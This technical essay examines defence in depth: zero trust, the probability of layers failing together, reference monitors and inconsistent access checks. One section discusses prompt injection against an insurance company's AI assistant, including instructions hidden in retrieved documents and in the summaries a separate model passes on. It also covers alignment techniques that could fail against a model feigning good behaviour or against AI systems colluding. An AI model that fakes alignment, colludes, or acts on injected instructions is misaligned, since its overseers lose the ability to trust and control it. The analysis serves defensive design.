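Google put a similar idea into practice after hackers broke into its network in 2009. Under its BeyondCorp design, which it first described publicly in 2014, an employee gets no extra privileges for being in a Google office. Requests for internal applications go through a proxy, which serves as a choke point and checks both the user and the device against the rules for that application. A thief with a stolen password would also need a computer that Google manages. Applications behind the proxy can still apply finer rules of their own.

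In 2020, NIST turned this approach into general guidance in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). The design puts a decision point and an enforcement point in front of each resource. The decision can depend on the user's identity, the condition of the device, recent activity and reports of current threats. NIST compares the space behind an enforcement point to an airport's departure area, where everyone has passed the same check and staff trust them all equally. The aim is to make that space as small as possible, ideally a single resource.

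Zero trust rearranged the layers of defence but did not replace them. NIST expects most organisations to run it alongside a defended perimeter for an indefinite period, and the decision point relies on information from other safeguards, such as logs and device checks. *Security in Depth*, a 2018 article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, still treats the boundary as the first layer of defence but says a firewall there is not enough. Ee and colleagues likewise describe zero trust as a supplement to older layered designs, which cloud computing, personal devices and remote work had made inadequate. Zero trust did reject the habit of trusting a request because it came from inside the network.

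It also revived complete mediation, the requirement to check every access, which Smith had judged "sensible but obsolete" in 2012. He argued that packet filters, virus scanners and mail servers each made only part of a decision. Eight years later, NIST was recommending a single decision for each request, based on what many such systems had found.

If the company followed NIST's design, it would put an enforcement point in front of the supplier database as well as the payments application. The agent's update tool would then need permission to connect, even from inside the office. But if the enforcement point checked only whether the tool could use the database, the tool might still be able to change an account number without involving the second employee. The company would have to include the second-employee requirement in the policy and give the enforcement point enough information to apply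 it.

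## How much protection extra layers give

Suppose the company buys a seventh safeguard for the supplier file, and the safeguard passes the test for a separate layer. The added protection depends on whether the new layer stops attacks that the other six miss.

The simplest calculation assumes that a layer's miss rate doesn't depend on which attacks reach it. If every layer misses one attack in ten, then 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the first layer, 10 get past the second, and 1 gets past the third. In general, if each of n independent layers misses an attack with probability p, the attack gets past all of them with probability p^n. This is called the product rule, and if the layers have different miss rates, those rates are multiplied together.

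Two layers are independent, in the strict sense used here, if learning that one missed an attack doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. Layers from different suppliers, running on different computers, may still not be independent.

### Many attempts

Attackers can try more than once, so *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (Lohn, 2019) extends the product rule to repeated attempts. If each of n layers misses an attack with probability p, the product rule gives a single attempt a p^n chance of success. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p^n)^N. With three layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

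| Layers, each missing 10% | One attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

Three more layers can offset a thousand times as many attempts. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, finds this encouraging for defenders who expect AI to multiply attacks. Even weak layers give strong protection if there are enough of them. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attempts at about 0.1%, and by the same formula 25 such layers would keep it at about that level against a million attempts.

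The formula applies only if the attempts are independent, as well as the layers. Lohn points out that worms and botnets mostly repeat one technique, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop every copy. A million copies then count as little more than one attempt. AI could change this by making each attempt different.

Extra layers give less protection if attackers can learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker needs ten attempts on average to beat each of three layers. If he has to beat all three in a single attempt, he needs 1,000 attempts on average. If each layer stays broken once he has beaten it, he needs about 30, and the defender has to rely mainly on noticing him before he finishes. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, where each defence takes 20 attempts to break on average and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The calculated chance that anybody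 gets through unnoticed is less than 5%.

That figure is too optimistic because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, when some will be lucky and need fewer. On any attempt, the attacker is about as likely to break the defence as to be caught, so he gets past each defence 51% of the time. His chance of getting past 15 in a row is about 1 in 22,000, so about four of the 100,000 attackers would get through.

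### Layers that miss the same attacks

A larger problem is that some attacks are harder than others for every layer to stop. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the consequences for separately written programs at NASA, and their reasoning also applies to security layers.

If two layers have the same strengths and weaknesses, and each misses a particular kind of attack with probability m, both miss it with probability m². Averaged over all the attacks that arrive, the probability that both fail is (mean of m)² + variance of m, where the variance measures how much m differs from one attack to another. Multiplying the two layers' average miss rates gives only the first term. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the variance is zero, and failures are independent, only if every input is equally hard.

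Suppose 90% of attacks are ordinary and pass a layer 2% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and pass it 82% of the time. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%). Both layers miss an ordinary attack 0.04% of the time and a hard one 67% of the time. Together they miss 6.8% of all attacks, compared with the 1% given by the product rule.

An attacker who knows which attacks are hard to catch will use only those. He gets past both layers 67% of the time, and past ten such layers 14% of the time. The company might have tested each layer on a typical mix of attacks, found a 10% miss rate, and concluded from the product rule that ten layers would let through one attack in ten billion.

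Lohn's 2019 model accounts for layers that fail together by multiplying the joint miss rate by a fixed factor for each added layer. In the example, a factor of 6.8 gives the right answer for two layers. For three layers it gives 4.6% instead of the true 5.5%, and the gap widens as more are added. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single number could describe how failures overlap, because the overlap varies from one input to another.

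The company is better protected if the layers have different weaknesses. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the general formula. The probability that both layers miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive if they tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. In the table below, the first layer is the one from the example, and each possible second layer misses 10% of attacks on average.

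| What the second layer misses | Both miss, usual mix of attacks | Both miss, attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of ordinary attacks, 82% of hard ones | 6.8% | 67% |
| 10% of each kind | 1% | 8.2% |
| 11% of ordinary attacks, 1% of hard ones | 0.28% | 0.82% |

These three products have the same average miss rate, but the last is by far the best purchase. It is worse than the first against ordinary attacks, but it catches the hard ones. Each further layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, a principle Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Less demanding approaches also help. Littlewood and Miller showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that building programs by different methods makes them less likely to fail at the same time.

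Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can describe attacks, though some security specialists object that attackers act deliberately. The defender still doesn't know what will come next or when, they reply, and probability is the way to reason about that uncertainty. They accept that attackers control the mix of attacks, so they want testers to report how well a product detects each category. A product's average detection rate over one mix may be a poor guide to how well it detects another.

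### Common causes

In the calculations so far, every layer works as its makers intended. In a common-cause failure, several layers fail at once, for example because a thief has stolen the password of an administrator who can switch off all the company's safeguards.

Suppose one administrator controls all of a company's security layers, and 1% of attacks defeat every layer through that shared control. Against the other 99%, three independent layers each miss 10%. The chance of a successful attack is then 1% + 99% × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. Even ten layers under the same administrator can't reduce it below 1%, so the company would gain more by putting some of them under someone else's control. A service that several layers share, such as a central login, can set the same kind of limit.

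Whether layers share a cause of failure depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each has about 13 times as much work to do. If all 13 have the same software flaw, the extra servers add little to his work. If he can corrupt one server in a way that subverts the rest, the extra servers help him, because he can start with any of the 13.

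### Experiments with programs and products

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the organisation runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

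In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. Knight and Leveson first gave each program an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

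Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But more than one program failed on the same case substantially more often than if their failures had been independent, and in some cases eight failed together. If every program had failed on 1% of cases, which is more than any of them did, independent failures would have produced a case with eight failures about once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. In questionnaires, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the most difficult, which may explain the shared failures.

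Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, and they all worked on the same problem, so the size of the effect may be different in other software. The result was also controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misstating what the experiment had involved. But the experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments of this kind, systems with several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

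The independence assumption would be hard to justify by testing more. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify it for systems that must almost never fail. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models have made programs easier to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are now experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If the same model writes all the versions, they may share its mistakes, as the students' programs shared theirs.

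Security products did better in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (Boggs, Du and Stolfo, 2014). A drive-by download infects a computer when its user visits a malicious web page. The researchers took a live feed of about a million spam emails a day and had deliberately vulnerable virtual machines open the links. Whenever a machine became infected, they saved the email, web addresses, network traffic and malicious file. They could then test a spam filter, a network monitor and an antivirus program on the same attack, even though each examines different data.

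The researchers recorded 1,463 infections from 730 emails over five and a half weeks. Many emails were slight variations on each other, so the researchers grouped them into 36 clusters. They counted a product as detecting a cluster only if the product raised an alert for every attack in the cluster, because an attacker needs only one attack to get through.

The best antivirus product detected 29 of the 36 clusters, and the best system for rating web domains detected 22. Together they detected 33 and missed 3. Independent products with the same detection rates would have missed 2.7 on average. Across all pairs of the more than 40 products, Boggs and colleagues found slightly more overlap than independence would produce, but some pairs had less. The spam filter SpamAssassin caught all three clusters that the best antivirus and domain products missed, and the network monitor Snort caught two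 of them.

The researchers also sent harmless copies of the emails to 360 people, and 17 of them clicked. The emails that fooled people were about as hard for the products to detect as the rest, so training employees could stop some attacks that software misses.

Timing mattered as much as the choice of product. On average, products detected 11.3 of the 36 clusters on the first scan and 27.3 after later updates. When a product missed an attack at first but later detected it, the delay averaged 5.7 days. If a company pays its suppliers every Friday, a layer that detects Monday's attack the following Monday is too late to stop the payment.

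These results probably overstate how well layered defences work. Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics* dates the data to spring 2012, and the attacks were mass mailings that relied largely on well-known exploits and were not chosen to beat a particular set of products. Boggs and colleagues expect cheap defences such as spam filters and domain ratings to begin failing against attackers who write to chosen victims from new, clean domains. They also left measuring false alarms to future work.

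The calculations also help explain Kewley and Lowry's warning about depth without breadth, which came from an experiment with attackers. If every layer defends only against the same class of attack, the miss rate for other classes stays near 100% however many layers there are.

### Layers around AI models

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, October 2026) applies the product rule to an insurance company's AI assistant. The assistant searches the company's documents to answer employees' questions, such as whether a policy covers water damage or what has happened to a particular claim. The book models what happens to different kinds of bad request as the company adds safeguards.

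In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In an indirect one, the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves. In unauthorised retrieval, an employee asks for a claim they have no right to see. The table gives the share of each kind of attempt that succeeds.

| Kind of request | Model's own training and prompt | With a filter on the user's input | With a filter on the output too | With a control aimed at this problem |
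|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 40% | 12% | 6% | none added |
| Indirect injection | 80% | 76% | 42% | 4.2% |
| Unauthorised retrieval | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The input filter hardly affects indirect injection because the retrieved document doesn't pass through it. A separate model without any permissions brings the rate down to 4.2% by reading untrusted documents and passing on only a structured summary. Unauthorised retrieval gets past every filter because the request looks normal. Only permissions on individual documents stop it, so the assistant has just one layer of protection against it, even if the system has several layers overall.

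Darapaneni and colleagues chose the detection rates for illustration and did not measure them. Their simulation agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but it used the same rates, so it checks only the arithmetic. The model is useful for showing which layers can act on which problem, but its percentages do not measure how well any real assistant is protected.

They also describe three ways the independence assumption would fail. A filter that uses a model from the same family as the assistant may be fooled by the same text. Filters that can't read Telugu, an Indian language, when it's written in Latin letters will all miss an attack written that way. An attacker may also hide an instruction in the summary that the separate model passes on, which defeats the separation.

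Filters also block legitimate requests, and each added filter can block more of them. In the model, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests, so an employee who asks 40 legitimate questions a day would have about two refused. If a company used five filters that each wrongly blocked 2.5% of requests, independently of each other, together they would block 12% of its legitimate requests.

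In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) found a similar drawback in a simulation of a four-layer filter for government chatbots. The filter detected 72.9% of adversarial scenarios but raised a false alarm on 13.8% of harmless ones. Flagging doubtful requests instead of blocking them all reduced the effective false-alarm rate to 2.9%. Detection also depended on the test. The filter detected 47% of requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and 70% of equivalent scenarios that Patil had written. Attackers who adapt to their target have defeated stacks of learned filters, so even a detection rate from a good public test is not safe to use in the product rule.

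The same question arises for methods that try to make the model itself safe. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

In the paper's comparison of seven techniques, the three that developers can most easily add to current models have almost the same weaknesses. These are feedback from human raters, feedback from another AI model, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. All three may fail if a model learns to feign good behaviour early in training, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. The only difference listed in the paper's table is that two of them are also vulnerable to AI systems colluding with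 each other.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining representation engineering with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, which representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering doesn't need a human judge, so it may still work when the arguments become too hard for people to follow. They think the two techniques together cover almost all the weaknesses they considered, though both could fail if a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

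Dung and Mai's analysis is a reasonable guide to which combinations of techniques to test, but it doesn't show how often they fail together. It counts a weakness whenever a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, so two techniques could share every weakness on the list and still rarely fail on the same occasion. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory. Nobody has yet shown that debate can be built into training a leading model at an acceptable cost.

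### When an extra layer reduces safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that a new layer can do active harm, beyond adding cost and false alarms. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he warned that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Each new guard is one more insider who might help thieves. Guards may become less watchful because they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

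The company's seventh safeguard could create the first of these problems. Suppose the product needs ten administrators, any of whom could use it to change the supplier file, and one person in a hundred would abuse that power. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is 9.6%. The product would have to prevent a lot of fraud to make up for that added risk.

But this argument applies only to layers that give more people the power to act alone, and many layers don't. If an account number changes only when two people agree, a single dishonest employee can't change it, and requiring a third approval would make fraud harder still. The insider problem also doesn't apply to a detector that can raise an alarm but can't change anything. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if an alarm from any one detector is enough, adding another detector can only increase the share of attacks detected.

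Sagan's point about watchfulness is harder to answer because it concerns how people behave when they know about the other layers. Suppose a careful clerk working alone misses 10% of false invoices. If a second employee is equally careful and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, and the company was safer with one clerk. Two equally careful employees do better than the lone clerk only if each misses less than about 32%. The company can measure their miss rates by slipping false invoices into their work and counting how many each misses.

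## What makes an access check reliable

An access check compares a request, such as one to open a supplier's record, with a fixed rule, so it need not make occasional mistakes. A clerk who checks invoices, by contrast, will always miss a few, and the company can only measure the miss rate and try to lower it. When an access check fails, somebody has usually bypassed it, altered it, or found a mistake in the program. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out what it would take to rule out all three.

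### The malicious user

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to either clear every user for the most secret data on the machine or pay for separate machines. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) estimated that solving this problem might save 20 to 40% of the cost of running the systems that handled classified data.

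Existing defences put a barrier around the computer and everyone who used it, so they didn't protect against what Anderson called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system. Manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents rather than deliberate attacks. Teams of experts who tried to break in, known as tiger teams, had always succeeded, and repairing the flaws they found didn't guarantee that no others remained. Even if a team failed, Anderson argued, the Air Force still wouldn't know whether the system was secure.

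The study's answer was the reference monitor, which Anderson traced to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. In the company's table, the cell for a clerk and one of that clerk's suppliers would contain "read" and "propose a change", while the receptionist's cell for the same supplier would be empty.

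### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson required the monitor to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The same requirements apply to the safeguards around an AI agent.

The company breaks the first requirement with the agent's update tool, which changes account numbers without calling the payments application's check. By Anderson's reasoning, a program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself. The company would have to make the update tool tamper-proof and analyse it completely, along with the language model that decides when to call it. Nobody knows how to analyse a language model completely, so routing the tool through the check would be far easier.

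Tampering can defeat even a check that runs every time. Suppose the payments application keeps its list of approvers in a database table that the application's own database account can update. A fraudster finds a flaw in the application's search box and uses it to add an accomplice to the list. The accomplice then approves a false account number. The check runs as designed and allows the change, because the fraudster has altered the list it relies on.

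The size of an access check matters because mistakes in it are hard to notice. Suppose the payments application has several hundred thousand lines of code, and its programmers wrote the rule that a second employee must approve a change separately for the web page, the mobile app and the bulk upload. The bulk upload compares login sessions instead of names, so a clerk can log out, log in again and approve their own change. Ordinary testing won't reveal this unless somebody thinks to try it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) defines "small enough" to mean that somebody can prove the mechanism correct.

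Anderson wanted that proof in two parts, first that an abstract model of the system is secure and then that the real system matches the model. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula soon supplied a model for military secrecy rules. They proved that if a system starts in a secure state and follows their rules for granting access, no sequence of operations can make it insecure. The proof doesn't cover a program that departs from the model, so the second part is still needed.

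Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call GCOS, and most of GCOS ran with that memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS as a whole didn't qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it, so it wasn't tamper-proof.

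Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor depends on working hardware, on other measures to protect the building and the communication lines, and on the system identifying each user correctly. If a thief logs in as a clerk, even a perfect monitor will grant the thief the clerk's access.

### The trusted computing base

The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, is one of *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government guides to computer security. The Defense Department first published it in 1983 and adopted a revised version as a standard in 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center. It gave evaluators the term *trusted computing base* for all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. The policy still holds if other parts fail or an attacker takes control of them.

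What belongs in the trusted computing base depends on the policy. For the rule requiring a second employee's approval, the company's trusted computing base includes the payments application, the database software, the operating system they run on and the hardware. It excludes the firewall, because the application would still hold back an unapproved change if the firewall failed.

The Orange Book warns that confidence becomes harder to justify as the amount of trusted code grows. As a hypothetical example, if programmers leave one exploitable mistake in every 20,000 lines on average, an access check of 2,000 lines has about a 10% chance of containing one. A trusted base of a million lines would contain about 50, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

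Adding security to a finished system tends to produce a large trusted base that spreads over much of the system, because the original designers had no reason to keep the sensitive parts together. Evaluators then have to rely on tests, which can't cover everything, and the Orange Book assigns such systems to its lower classes. Anderson had earlier criticized the add-on packages of the time, writing that patching a system tended to hide the ways in while doing little about the underlying problems.

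This affects what kind of layer the company should buy. If the seventh safeguard needs a database account that can change supplier records, it becomes part of the trusted base, because a flaw in it could put a false account number into the file. A safeguard that can only refuse requests stays outside the trusted base, because a flaw in it might delay payments or let an attack pass to the next layer but could not itself change an account number.

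### Principles for and against sharing

Four of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975 apply to how a company should arrange its checks. *Complete mediation*, the rule that every access needs a check, also applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of programs that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. Suppose the payments application looks up a clerk's permissions only at login. If the clerk moves to marketing at noon, they can still read bank details until they log out.

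*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it because mistakes that allow unwanted access don't show up in normal use, since normal users don't try improper requests. Finding these mistakes requires inspecting the program line by line, which is practical only if the program is short.

Under *fail-safe defaults*, the system refuses any request that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind Anderson's study. If the company adds a table for foreign suppliers and forgets to write rules for it, a clerk who can't open the table will soon complain, and the company will learn of the mistake. If the system allowed requests by default, the receptionist could read every foreign supplier's bank details, and nobody would complain because nobody would be locked out.

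The principle of *least common mechanism* is to share little machinery between users, because shared machinery can accidentally carry information from one user to another and has to satisfy everyone who uses it. NIST's version, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*, implies that different components should avoid using the same mechanism to access a resource.

Complete mediation, however, is a reason for the company to share one check. The easiest way to be sure that every request for the supplier file is checked is to send the payments application, the reporting tool and the agent's update tool through the same check. Economy of mechanism is another reason, since the company then has one check to inspect instead of three. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a sign of possible trouble that designers should review, and did not regard the principles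 as absolute rules. A sensible compromise is to share the check and as little else as possible. For example, the three programs don't need common temporary files or a common database account. A mistake in the shared check would still affect all three.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Anderson's monitor both makes the access decision and enforces it. The access control framework in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1996), which has the same text as ITU's *Information technology* (1995), assigns these jobs to separate functions.

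*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) uses the terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point" to describe how a network handles programs' requests to reserve bandwidth. A router (the enforcement point) receives the request, checks with a policy server (the decision point) whether to accept it, and enforces the decision. The router must check even if the request contains none of the information the policy needs. Otherwise a user could avoid the policy by leaving that information out.

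Yavatkar and colleagues also let a router check its own rules first. If those rules refuse the request, the router can reject it at once, but it must still inform the policy server. Otherwise, the server makes the final decision. The server can also contact the router later to change an earlier decision, which helps with the problem of remembered answers. When the clerk moves to marketing, a central decision point could notify the payments application immediately.

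The Open Group's *Authorization (AZN) API* (2000) gave programmers a standard way to call a decision service from their applications. Flask, an operating system design, similarly separated decisions from enforcement inside a single machine. Present-day policy engines work similarly. Open Policy Agent, a free one, receives the details of a request as structured data, applies the organisation's rules, and returns a decision that the calling program must still enforce.

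Splitting the work makes rules easier to change, but it enlarges the trusted computing base. The company now depends on the decision service, the enforcement point in each application, the connection between them, and the staff list and other records that supply the facts.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk enters a new account number for a supplier at 10:05, and the payments application stores it as a pending change. At 10:20 a colleague presses "approve". If the company uses a separate decision point, the approval goes through five steps:

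1. The payments application, which is the enforcement point, intercepts the approval before anything reaches the supplier's record.
2. The application gathers the attributes that the decision depends on. Besides the familiar ones, such as the time and the person's identity, The Open Group lists the security of the connection and the strength of the login. This decision also depends on an earlier event, because the decision point has to know who entered the change. A cash machine network similarly has to remember what each customer has withdrawn that day to enforce a daily limit.
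3. The decision point applies the rule that the approver must work in accounts and must not be the person who entered the change. Both conditions hold, so it returns "allow".
4. The application writes the new number into the supplier's record. It must be the number the colleague saw. If the clerk could edit the pending change after step 3, the colleague would have approved one account and the company would pay another.
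5. The application records both employees' names, the change, the decision and the time. The Orange Book calls for enough detail to trace an event to a specific individual. Refusals belong in the record too, since a clerk who keeps trying to approve their own changes is worth investigating.

If the decision point doesn't respond at step 3, a fail-safe default leaves the change pending. The supplier may be paid late, but a fraudster can't get a false number approved by disabling the decision point.

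### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed mechanisms, including reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program run and stop it when its next step would break the policy. These mechanisms can base their decisions on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or what it might have done instead.

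Let σ stand for one complete run of a program and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- If the steps so far break the policy, no later steps can put that right.
- If σ breaks the policy, then σ[..i] already breaks it for some finite i.

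Together, these conditions mean that every violation occurs at a definite step. Computer scientists call policies that meet them *safety properties*. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. After that, the monitor blocks any attempt to send. The company could use the same rule to stop its agent from emailing anyone after reading bank details.

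A monitor can't enforce the rule that every proposed change must eventually get an answer, because however long a clerk has waited, the answer might still come later. A five-day deadline would let the monitor detect a violation, but not prevent one. Basin and colleagues (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and it can only observe the passing of time. A monitor that can only stop a program therefore can't make a colleague answer before the deadline. They also describe work by Ligatti and others on monitors that can insert actions. Such a monitor could reject the change itself when the deadline arrives.

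Rules about what people can infer fail the first condition. Suppose a clerk types a guess at another supplier's account number, and the application replies that the number is already in use. The reply reveals something only because a different guess would have produced a different reply, but the monitor has access only to the guess and reply that occurred. In practice, designers use a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as never showing that message, although clerks then no longer learn about genuine duplicates.

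Schneider's analysis also supports layering. If several monitors check the same request in turn, together they enforce all of their policies, because any one of them can block it. The company can therefore divide a complicated policy among layers, and adding a monitor won't let through anything the others would block. But this applies only to requests that pass through every monitor, and the agent's update tool bypassed one.

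## How security layers come to disagree

The agent could change an account number on its own because its update tool and the payments application made different decisions about the same request. *Consistency* means that a request gets the same decision whichever route it takes and whichever layer checks it. Two requests are the same if they have the same subject, action, resource and conditions, even if their form differs. A clerk pressing "save" in the payments application and an agent calling the update tool on the clerk's behalf are making the same request if both would put the same new number in the same supplier's record.

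Two routes are consistent if they allow exactly the same requests. Two layers are consistent if they make the same decision on every request that both have a rule about. The definition for layers is limited to those requests because most layers enforce only part of a policy. For example, a firewall may let in a receptionist's connection and the payments application may then refuse the receptionist. The two layers are still consistent, because the firewall has no rule about receptionists.

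Consistent layers can still be wrong. If every route let the receptionist read bank details, the company would have perfect consistency and no secrecy.

### Layers in series, routes in parallel

A request on a single route passes through the layers in series, so it gets through only if every layer allows it. If Aᵢ is the set of requests that layer i allows, a route with n layers allows the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ. Adding a layer can shrink this set but can't enlarge it.

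Routes combine in the opposite way. Somebody who wants the supplier file needs only one route that allows it, so the company as a whole allows the union of what its routes allow, R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ R₃. Adding a route can enlarge this set but can't shrink it.

Suppose the company has 200 employees, all with a company login. They can reach the supplier file through the payments application, a reporting tool, or a backup share, a network folder where the database administrator keeps an unencrypted copy for quick repairs. The table shows how many employees can read one supplier's account number.

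| Route | Checks | Employees who can read the number |
|---|---|---|
| Payments application | Office network, login, job in accounts, assignment to this supplier | 1 |
| Reporting tool | Login, job in accounts or purchasing | 20 |
| Backup share | Login | 200 |

All 200 employees can read the number through the backup share, though the managers may believe that four checks protect it and only one clerk can read it. Adding a fifth check to the payments application would leave the total at 200, while deleting the share would cut it to 20. The total across all routes can also be larger than the number of people any one route admits. If the reporting tool admitted three outside auditors who had no login for the share, 203 people could read the number.

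The company has to work out the union separately for each action. The reporting tool can't change anything, and a false number in the backup copy does no harm unless somebody restores the copy. The share is therefore the weakest route for reading the file but not for altering it.

The same reasoning applies to checks that sometimes miss an attack. If each check misses 10% of attacks, independently of the others, a thief gets through the payments application 0.01% of the time, the reporting tool 1% of the time and the share 10% of the time. A thief who tries each route once has about a 10.9% chance of success. Adding a fifth check to the payments application leaves that chance at about 10.9%, but adding a second check to the share reduces it to about 2%.

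Layers and routes can disagree in four ways:

- One route has no check.
- Two routes apply different rules to the same act.
- Two layers read the same input differently.
- A decision is out of date when the enforcement point acts on it.

Missing checks and unequal rules enlarge the union of what the layers allow. When layers interpret the same request differently or rely on outdated decisions, the intersection becomes a less reliable limit, because a layer approves one action and the system then performs another.

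### A route without a check

Android once gave apps three ways to end a phone call. One system service required a permission that only the system could hold. Another required the permission to make calls, which any app can request from the user. A third component ended calls whenever it received a certain internal message and didn't check who had sent it, so an app with no permissions could end the user's call.

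In *Kratos*, Shao, Ott and colleagues (2016) found this fault in Android by using a program of the same name to search for differences in security checks. They had no complete list of which operations needed protection, so they compared the routes to each operation. The program traces which internal operations each interface open to apps can reach and records the checks along the way. It then reports any two interfaces that reach the same operation through different checks. The researchers examined each report by hand to confirm it and to see whether an ordinary app could exploit it.

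| Version of Android | Reported | Confirmed | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| 5.0 | 61 | 50 | 11 |
| 5.1 | 63 | 49 | 10 |
| M preview | 73 | 58 | 8 |
| HTC One (4.4.2) | 29 | 20 | 8 |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 (4.4.2) | 128 | 102 | 10 |

Disagreements grew with the number of routes. The Samsung phone had 159 system services, compared with 70 in Google's Android 4.4, and it had more than six times as many confirmed inconsistencies. More companies had also worked on the phone's code, so the number of services may not be the only reason.

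Many of the exploitable cases were the same fault repeated across versions, leaving 14 separate vulnerabilities. Eleven of these involved interfaces that Android hid from app developers but did not block. The consequences included a crash of the whole system and a web proxy that could intercept the phone's traffic. But Google's security team rated every vulnerability it had responded to as low severity, so the study is better evidence that inconsistency is common than that it is disastrous.

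Some comments in Android's code suggest how the gaps arose. A programmer had written "Do we need a permissions check here?" beside one unprotected method. According to another comment, only the device's administrator may call the method that sets how long the screen stays on, but the method had no check. Samsung had added its own version of that method, with a check.

Because Kratos compares the routes to an operation, it reports nothing if every route lacks a check. It also cannot determine which of two different rules is right.

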